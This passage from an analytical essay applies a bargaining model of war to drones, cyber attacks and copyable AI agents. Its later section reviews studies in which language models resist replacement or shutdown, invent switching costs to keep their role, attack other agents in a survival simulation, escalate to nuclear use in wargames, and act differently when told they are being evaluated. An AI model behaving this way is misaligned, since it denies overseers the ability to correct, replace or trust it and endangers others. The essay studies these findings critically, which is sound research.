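Restraint after losing a drone could encourage the other side to attack. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people are more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they don't expect retaliation. A country that never retaliates might therefore lose more drones, though each loss would be less likely to start a war.

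These results need not contradict the bargaining model, in which war is more likely when the sides have less to lose from it. The aircraft determined only what the team had already lost. A strike could still have killed Katunians and led to a war with American casualties, and several players gave the risk of escalation as a reason to hold back. Two AI agents with secure backups might care as little about a lost copy as these players did about a lost drone. But if a full-scale war would also do them little harm, they would not have the players' main reason for restraint.

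### Threats that cost little to carry out

Cheap weapons can also affect a dispute before anyone uses them. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that low costs can make threats more believable. Lindsay draws on this work to suggest that automated forces could hurt a target badly while costing the attacker almost nothing.

Suppose A threatens to attack unless B gives up something worth 0.10 of the prize, and an attack would force B to give it up. If attacking would cost A 0.15, A would lose by carrying out the threat, so B can ignore it. If drones reduce that cost to 0.01, A would gain 0.09 by attacking, so B has good reason to believe the threat and may give way without a fight. Cheap weapons would then increase coercion but not necessarily violence.

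Lindsay thinks the threat might still fail, because credible coercion also depends on showing a willingness to accept losses. A country might send machines because they are the best weapon for the job, or because it is unwilling to lose anyone. The target can't tell which, so it may doubt that the country would continue if the fight became bloody, and it might attack civilians to find out.

These arguments are about different threats. Drones make a country's threat to keep sending them, perhaps for years, more believable, but Walsh warns that they may make its threats to send troops less believable. A militant group that could survive drone strikes but not an invasion might therefore hold out longer against a country that relied on drones. The group would then be unsure how costly a larger war would be for the country relative to the stakes, and in the earlier models this uncertainty can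 lead it to ask for too much.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The longest drone campaign took place in Pakistan. Farooq et al. (2020), in *Predators and peace*, count more than 400 American strikes in the Waziristan region between 2004 and 2014. The strikes reportedly killed up to 3,096 people, including up to 960 civilians.

In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) studied whether drone strikes led to more terrorism. They found that civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, though many critics had expected these deaths to drive people to join the militants. Strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets.

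Gartzke and Walsh's explanation is that drones made remote areas dangerous for the militants, so they moved their operations to the cities. They knew the ground less well there and the government was stronger, so they turned to attacking civilians. Walsh adds that most of the groups couldn't strike the United States but could put pressure on the Pakistani government, which helped the Americans find targets.

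Other research is more favourable to drones. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* finds that the American programme was associated with about nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, where there had been about 21 a month the year before. Both findings could be correct if some of the violence moved from the tribal areas to the cities. A study of the tribal areas would then miss the added harm in the cities, and a study of urban terrorism would miss the drop in attacks in the tribal areas.

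*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive?* looks beyond Pakistan to all eighteen countries that had armed drones, using data from 2001 to 2019. It finds that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism in the countries that ran them. Terrorism could still have increased elsewhere. The United States, for example, could have become safer while Pakistani cities became more dangerous.

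Drone strikes can also make it harder to reach a deal. Farooq and colleagues' fieldwork suggests that they contributed to the failure of peace efforts between the Pakistani government and the Pakistani Taliban. The killing of leaders, civilian deaths, and both sides' loss of credibility as negotiating partners were among the causes, and the strikes produced some but not all of these problems. Walsh writes that operators often couldn't tell which group a militant belonged to, so members of every group were in danger, which may have pushed rival groups to work together.

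People who had no part in the decision to fight suffered much of the harm. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that, across dozens of American strikes in Yemen from 2010 to 2012, a strike displaced 5 per cent of the nearby population on average, even if it killed no civilians. This harm widens the bargaining range only if the militants' leaders or the government that sends the drones cares about the displaced families.

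### Cyber attacks

Cyber attacks also spare the attacker's own people, but they are harder to use as a threat. A country can display its drones, but if it reveals how it could break into an enemy's network, the enemy can fix the weakness. Lindsay gives this as one reason deterrence is not very useful in cyber operations.

Cyber weapons are especially awkward for the bargaining model because they reduce the attacker's costs, while this secrecy makes the attacker's strength hard to judge. Suppose a secret weapon could raise its owner's chance of winning by anything from 0 to 20 percentage points. The rival then faces an uncertainty of W = 0.2, however little the weapon costs to use. The owner could prove its strength only by revealing enough to lose some of it.

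A cyber attack can also use up the secret flaw it relies on. Once the victim finds and repairs the flaw, the attacker may need another way in. A country that uses its best cyber weapon in a minor dispute may not have it for a major one, and that loss can far outweigh the work that went into the attack.

The costly lottery assumes that a fight decides who gets the prize, but cyber attacks often don't decide it. They can disrupt a government without being able to occupy territory, and the victim can often repair the damage. Suppose each exchange of cyber attacks costs the two sides a total of 0.02 of the prize and has a one in ten chance of settling the dispute. If they continue until it is settled, they can expect ten exchanges and a total cost of 0.2. In the model of uncertain strength with W = 0.2, an expected cost of 0.2 is enough to keep the peace, whereas a decisive fight that cost 0.02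 would break out 90 per cent of the time. If the sides stop after one or two exchanges, they lose little but still have the same dispute.

A cyber attack may be more useful for responding without starting a larger conflict. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyber attack instead of airstrikes. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board the drone. American officials later said the cyber attack had hurt Iran's ability to target oil tankers.

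Lin-Greenberg's players also saw cyber attacks as milder than airstrikes. Teams that had an American crew killed considered cyber operations and sanctions but generally thought them too weak a response. One officer suggested combining a cyber attack with a physical one. The games did not test how victims of a cyber attack respond, so they can't show whether the other side would see it as equally mild.

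### How AI changes the price of an attack

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warned that AI could make cyber conflict less costly, but lowering the cost of each attack doesn't necessarily lower C, because attackers may launch more attacks. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, each of which costs it 0.001 of the prize and does an average of 0.001 in damage. Each side loses 0.01, so C is 0.02. AI then cuts the attacker's cost per attempt to 0.0001.

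| What happens after attempts become cheaper | Attacker's cost | Target's cost | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker still makes ten attempts | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| The attacker makes a hundred attempts | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| The attacker makes a hundred, but better defences stop nine tenths of the damage | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the attacker uses the savings to attack more often, C rises more than fivefold and the bargaining range widens, but the target has to choose between heavier damage and worse terms. Better defences protect the target but shrink the range again. Restoring a wide range without leaving anyone exposed would require higher costs for the attacker, for example through reliable retaliation or legal penalties.

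Using AI may also cost armies more than the price of their weapons suggests. Lindsay argues that as AI makes prediction easier, the data and human judgment needed alongside it become more valuable. Armies that use AI tend to become more complex and to rely more on people. A drone may fly without a pilot but still depend on many people who gather intelligence, choose targets and coordinate with other units.

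Many plans for military AI rely on speed, stealth and surprise, which could increase the advantage of striking first. Lindsay also expects fights between automated forces to be chaotic and hard to predict. If so, AI could increase uncertainty about who would win while reducing the attacker's costs, and both changes would make war more likely.

Finally, AI could raise the stakes. Lindsay's example is Taiwan, which might matter more to the United States because it makes advanced chips. That would lower C even if a war did as much damage as before.

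### More conflicts or milder ones

Cheap weapons might add new conflicts or replace more destructive ones. Brunstetter and Braun, whose work Walsh and Schulzke discuss, expect drones to do both, by making small interventions easier and by helping states avoid the cycles of escalation that lead to major wars. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) uses wargames, surveys and other evidence to reach a similar conclusion, that drones make conflict more frequent but drone operations are less likely to escalate.

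Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened without the cheap weapons. Suppose a conventional war costs the two sides 0.40 of the prize. A new weapon lets them fight for 0.02 instead, but 5 per cent of these cheap fights escalate into conventional war. The expected cost of a fight is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.039 of the prize. The table uses the model of uncertain strength and assumes that every fight starts with the new weapon once it exists.

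| Uncertainty about strength (W) | Weapons available | Chance of any fight | Chance of a conventional war | Expected loss, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Conventional only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | Cheap weapon too | 80.5% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | Conventional only | 33% | 33% | 13.3% |
| 0.6 | Cheap weapon too | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |

When W is 0.2, the danger of a conventional war keeps the peace if neither side has the new weapon. Introducing the weapon causes all the fights that occur, including a few conventional wars. When W is 0.6, a conventional war breaks out a third of the time without the new weapon. Introducing it leads to almost three times as many fights, but conventional wars become much rarer and the sides lose far less on average.

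The United States was unlikely to invade Yemen or Libya to kill the militants it attacked there with drones, so many of those strikes probably added to the violence. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the use of a drone may have prevented something worse, because the loss of a crewed plane could have given the United States a reason to launch airstrikes. But if the United States would not have risked a crewed plane there, the incident would not have happened without the drone.

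How often a small fight grows into a large one therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence gives only a rough idea. None of the six available cases led to airstrikes in response: Russia's loss of a drone in 2015, the American loss in 2019 and Lin-Greenberg's four drone games. The two real incidents illustrate the argument and are not a random sample. Even if half of all such losses led to strikes, all four teams in the games would hold back about 6 per cent of the time. The true rate of retaliation could be close to zero or well above 10 per cent.

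The next table shows why that range matters. It keeps W at 0.2, the cheap fight at 0.02 and the conventional war at 0.40, and assumes that both sides know the risk of escalation.

| Chance that a cheap fight grows into a conventional war | Expected cost of starting a fight (C) | Chance of any fight | Chance of a conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.039 | 80.5% | 4.0% |
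| 10% | 0.058 | 71% | 7.1% |
| 25% | 0.115 | 42.5% | 10.6% |
| 40% | 0.172 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 0.210 | 0% | 0% |

The two sides fight often but lose little if drone and cyber fights never escalate to conventional war, and neither side starts a fight if half of them escalate. Conventional war is most likely when about a quarter escalate, because that risk is too low to deter the first attack but high enough to cause serious wars. Leaders who underestimate the risk can end up even worse off. If the true rate is 25 per cent but both sides think it is zero, they start fights 90 per cent of the time, and more than one dispute in five becomes a conventional war.

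The danger of escalation keeps the expected loss from a small fight high only if the sides that decide whether to fight would lose a lot in the larger war. Two copyable agents might lose just 0.05 of the prize between them in an all-out war. Even if 10 per cent of their small fights grew into one, the expected loss from starting a fight would be only 0.023, and the chance of a fight would be 88.5 per cent instead of 71 per cent. If one side is human and would lose 0.30 in an all-out war, the expected loss rises to about 0.05 and the chance of a fight falls to about 75 per cent.

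## How current AI models treat shutdown and the cost of conflict

The worry about copyable agents rests on the premise that an agent with backups loses little when it is shut down, and on the prediction that agents with less to lose will fail to reach a deal more often. Researchers have begun to test language models, which power most of today's AI agents, on questions closely related to both, usually by describing a situation in text and asking the model what it would do.

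### Replacement by a better model

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 software-upgrade scenarios. In each, a company could keep its current AI system or switch to a candidate that scored up to five percentage points higher on average across several tests. Each model answered every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the candidate. The study counted a model as biased on a scenario if it chose to keep the current system when it had that role but chose the upgrade when it was the candidate.

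Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 78 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two points better. In those cases, models playing the current system often mentioned switching costs that weren't in the scenario.

A model might argue for whichever side it is assigned. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to compare the two systems as an outsider. The models' answers as the candidate mostly matched their answers as the outsider, so the inconsistency came mainly from their resistance to being replaced when they played the current system. This doesn't show that the models treat replacement as a loss, because a model may read "current system" as a role it is supposed to defend. A low rate of inconsistency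 doesn't show good judgment either. When given real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

Other evidence on shutdown has similar problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies, one covering 16 models, in which models acted to preserve themselves. It concludes that the scenarios were so pointed that we can't tell from the results whether the models were preserving themselves as a means to a goal or reacting to the set-up. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the evidence is thin and that unclear instructions explain part of the apparent resistance.

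A strong wish to survive could also cause fights. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 per cent, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. An agent that expects to die if it keeps the peace has little to lose by attacking, so having a backup copy might make it less likely to fight. In the bargaining model, a backup makes fighting more likely when the danger of destruction comes from the fight itself.

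### Whether a surviving copy makes a difference

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a surviving copy makes shutdown more acceptable. They trained five versions of each of five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and taught each version a different answer to what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Another learned that it was only the process running at that moment. The training texts described what the model was and when it would end, but left out any wish to survive.

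The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. The replacement was either an identical copy running elsewhere or an unrelated system that could do the job equally well. They usually collected 64 answers per scenario from each version. The table shows averages across the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Said an identical copy was itself | Approved shutdown if an identical copy took over | Approved shutdown if an unrelated system took over |
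|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without the extra training, the models approved shutdown slightly less often when a copy survived than when an unrelated system took over. So by default, these models did not answer as one would expect of an agent that counts a backup as its own survival. After the training, a surviving copy raised approval from 18 to 74 per cent for models that identified with their weights, but only from 5 to 11 per cent for models that identified with the running process.

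If answers like these carried over to real conflicts, developers would face a tradeoff. A model that identifies with its weights accepts the loss of one copy, which makes it easier to switch off but harder to deter. The threat of losing every copy might still deter such models, because they refused 45 percentage points more often than before the training when the plan was to delete all copies of the weights and install different ones. Backups would matter little to a model that identifies with the running process, so it would have more to lose in any conflict, but it would also object to almost every shutdown.

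The training had the side effect of changing how often the models approved copying themselves, which matters for shifts in power. Without the training, they approved 15 per cent of proposals to make an extra copy of themselves with no practical benefit. Versions that identified with something copyable approved between 42 and 53 per cent.

Migliarini and colleagues found a weaker effect of continuity without any training. When they described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the current system, one Qwen3 model's rate of biased answers fell from 77 to 68 per cent. The rate for a version that reasons at length before answering fell from 33 to 17 per cent, but its normal rate had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, so the drop may be partly noise.

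Developers have not settled what their models should identify with. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published rules forbid its assistant to pursue self-preservation for its own sake but don't define the self. Anthropic's rules describe Claude as a character that a neural network produces, and leave the relation between the two open. Philosophers also disagree. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view that a model's mind lies in the lasting machinery that produces a particular persona, and the rival view that each conversation has its own mind. The main objection to the first view is that separate conversations share no memories or intentions. If the second view is right, restarting a model from its stored weights would not bring back the mind that ended with a conversation.

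### Bargaining when failure brings nothing

Language models usually reach a deal in price negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 AI agents each haggle 1,800 times with a simulated buyer or seller whose price limit they didn't know. The strongest models closed nearly all the deals that were possible, though some got better prices than others. Both sides always got nothing if they failed to agree, which is equivalent to C = 1. Because this never varied, the results can't show whether the agents would settle less often if they lost less by failing to agree.

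Agents can also lose value by agreeing too late. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 98.9 per cent of talks ended in a deal, but talks took three rounds on average, where ideally rational bargainers would need 1.25. After delay costs, the agents kept 66 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 96 per cent for the ideal bargainers. Counting only failed deals would leave out most of the loss, as it would in Babcock and colleagues' experiment with people.

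Breakdowns were far more common in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. An escalating exchange occurred in all of those trials and in only 2.7 per cent of the successful ones. The tasks and rules also differed, so the gap between 69 and 99 per cent agreement cannot be attributed to the cost of failure.

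Some models also reveal information that a careful bargainer would hide. In the house-price negotiations in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), language-model buyers always opened at the bottom of the price range when they could exchange only numbers, and GPT-4.1 mini sellers revealed their reservation values early. People opened closer to the middle of the range. Rivals who reveal their limits are easier to reach a deal with, so weak bargainers might fight less than the theory predicts for skilled ones.

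Several experiments have changed the size of the payoffs, but not the cost of conflict alone. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated game by the same factor. This leaves C unchanged, so a rational player who cares only about payoffs should ignore it. Yet as the factor rose from 0.01 to 1,000, the share of play that fitted a strategy of never cooperating fell from 44 to 28 per cent. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the direction of the effect depends on the model, and Mistral Large moved the opposite way from GPT-4o. In one setting, with prompts in Vietnamese and small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties. If an experiment lowered C by shrinking the numbers, this kind of confusion could easily look like an effect of lower conflict costs.

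### Simulated crises

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, let copies of the same model choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. One attack ended the game. From best to worst, the results for each side were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, a war in which both attacked, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games in every version of the game.

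War broke out in 65 per cent of games between two agents and 81 per cent of games among three. It broke out in every game when the agents knew the game would last ten rounds, because each had reason to attack before the other did. When the agents could exchange messages, the rate dropped to 42.5 per cent. Messages had also reduced fighting among the students in Abbink and colleagues' experiment.

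The instructions gave the agents only a ranking of the outcomes. War ranked below peace, but the instructions didn't specify by how much, so a war that destroyed 2 per cent of what the agents had would fit them as well as one that destroyed 90 per cent. Chupilkin used a ranking so that the findings wouldn't depend on particular numbers, but this means the game has no value of C to vary.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight options involved concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

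The conflict cost C of a nuclear war is enormous, so the bargaining model suggests there should be plenty of room for a deal. But every game ended with a clear winner. If the models were only trying to win, they had little to bargain over and nothing real to lose in the war. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and all of its games with a deadline. A side about to lose everything gives up little by escalating, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne did not vary the cost of war separately.

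Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying C in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models for advice in 76 crises, part of a larger set of questions that produced about 380,000 answers. Some versions of a crisis included a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger, which raises the stakes and so lowers C.

When the added text included that sentence and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and none did so significantly less often. The increase fits the prediction, but mentioning a nuclear strike may have been enough to cause it. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

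In Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice test, models recommended actual nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of crisis answers, far below the rates in Payne's games. Each question stood alone, so conflicts could not build up over several turns as they could in Payne's games, where models had to respond to each other. The multiple-choice format also left out conditional offers. In a smaller test that let models reject the listed options, all 14 answers that did so in arms-control scenarios proposed conditional cooperation. An experiment about bargaining would have to allow such offers.

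### What the answers may reflect

The same answers could come from a model that weighs its own losses, one that plays a role, or one that repeats what people have written. Jensen and colleagues' models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. In a smaller sample where they advised China, the models cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first in a quarter of their answers. They were evidently drawing on what they had learned about those countries. Similarly, a model that objects to deletion may be repeating the fears of human authors or of fictional robots.

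Hao and Ho's results suggest that such attitudes are easy to change, since plain statements about identity were enough to change them. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) also links misbehaviour under threat to a persona vector, a pattern of internal activity associated with a character trait, and finds that adjusting the vector changes the behaviour. An imitated fear can still affect what an agent does, but a developer or user may be able to switch it on or off. An opponent would then find it hard to know what the agent would treat as a loss.

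Models may also act differently when they suspect a test. With the sentence "This is an evaluation", the share of biased answers from Migliarini and colleagues' reasoning model fell from 33 to 20 per cent, again within the normal variation between runs. The sentence made almost no difference to the version without long reasoning. In the energy simulation, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when the prompt called it a game. Those figures are consistent with only six trials in each condition, with attacks in five of the six and then in one of the six. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

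A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival or researcher who tried to infer such an agent's reservation value from one answer could be badly wrong.

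### An experiment with backups

No study seems to vary the cost of conflict for agents that know they have backups. Such a study could follow the rules of the model of uncertain strength, with two agents bargaining over 100 points. Agent A makes the demand and knows only that its chance of winning a fight is between 40 and 60 per cent, so W is 0.2. Each agent loses 1, 5 or 10 points in a fight, so C is 0.02, 0.1 or 0.2. The prize and the uncertainty stay the same throughout.

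A fight also deletes both agents' weights and memory, whoever wins. Half the pairs learn that the operators will restore both agents from backups, and the other half learn that no backups exist. Both agents know which case applies, so the backups add no uncertainty about costs.

If permanent deletion is as bad for each agent as losing 5 points, and deletion followed by full restoration is no loss, then missing backups add 0.1 to C, and the model predicts these results.

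| C, counting only points | Failed deals with backups | Failed deals without backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

Language models are unlikely to match these figures exactly, just as Abbink and colleagues' students didn't match theirs. The differences between conditions matter more. If deals fail more often at low C but backups make no difference, the agents are responding to points and not to their own deletion. If backups make a difference only at low C, as in the table, tests that use only high C would miss the effect.

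Some further comparisons would help to rule out the other explanations:

- The same model could advise two other agents that face the same choice. If backups change its advice as much as they change its own demands, it is probably reasoning about the story and not protecting itself.
- Hao and Ho plan to release their trained models. Backups should matter a lot to the versions that identify with their weights and very little to those that identify with the running process.
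- The researchers could multiply all the points by ten, reword the instructions and call some of the negotiations a game. None of this changes C, so any effect would measure how much the wording matters.

When the failure rate is near 50 per cent, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 400 independent negotiations per condition, or 2,400 for the six conditions in the table. That is far fewer than Jensen and colleagues' 380,000 answers. Merely describing a deletion may still have little effect on a model, so a later version could use agents that have built up records over weeks of work and actually erase those records after a fight.
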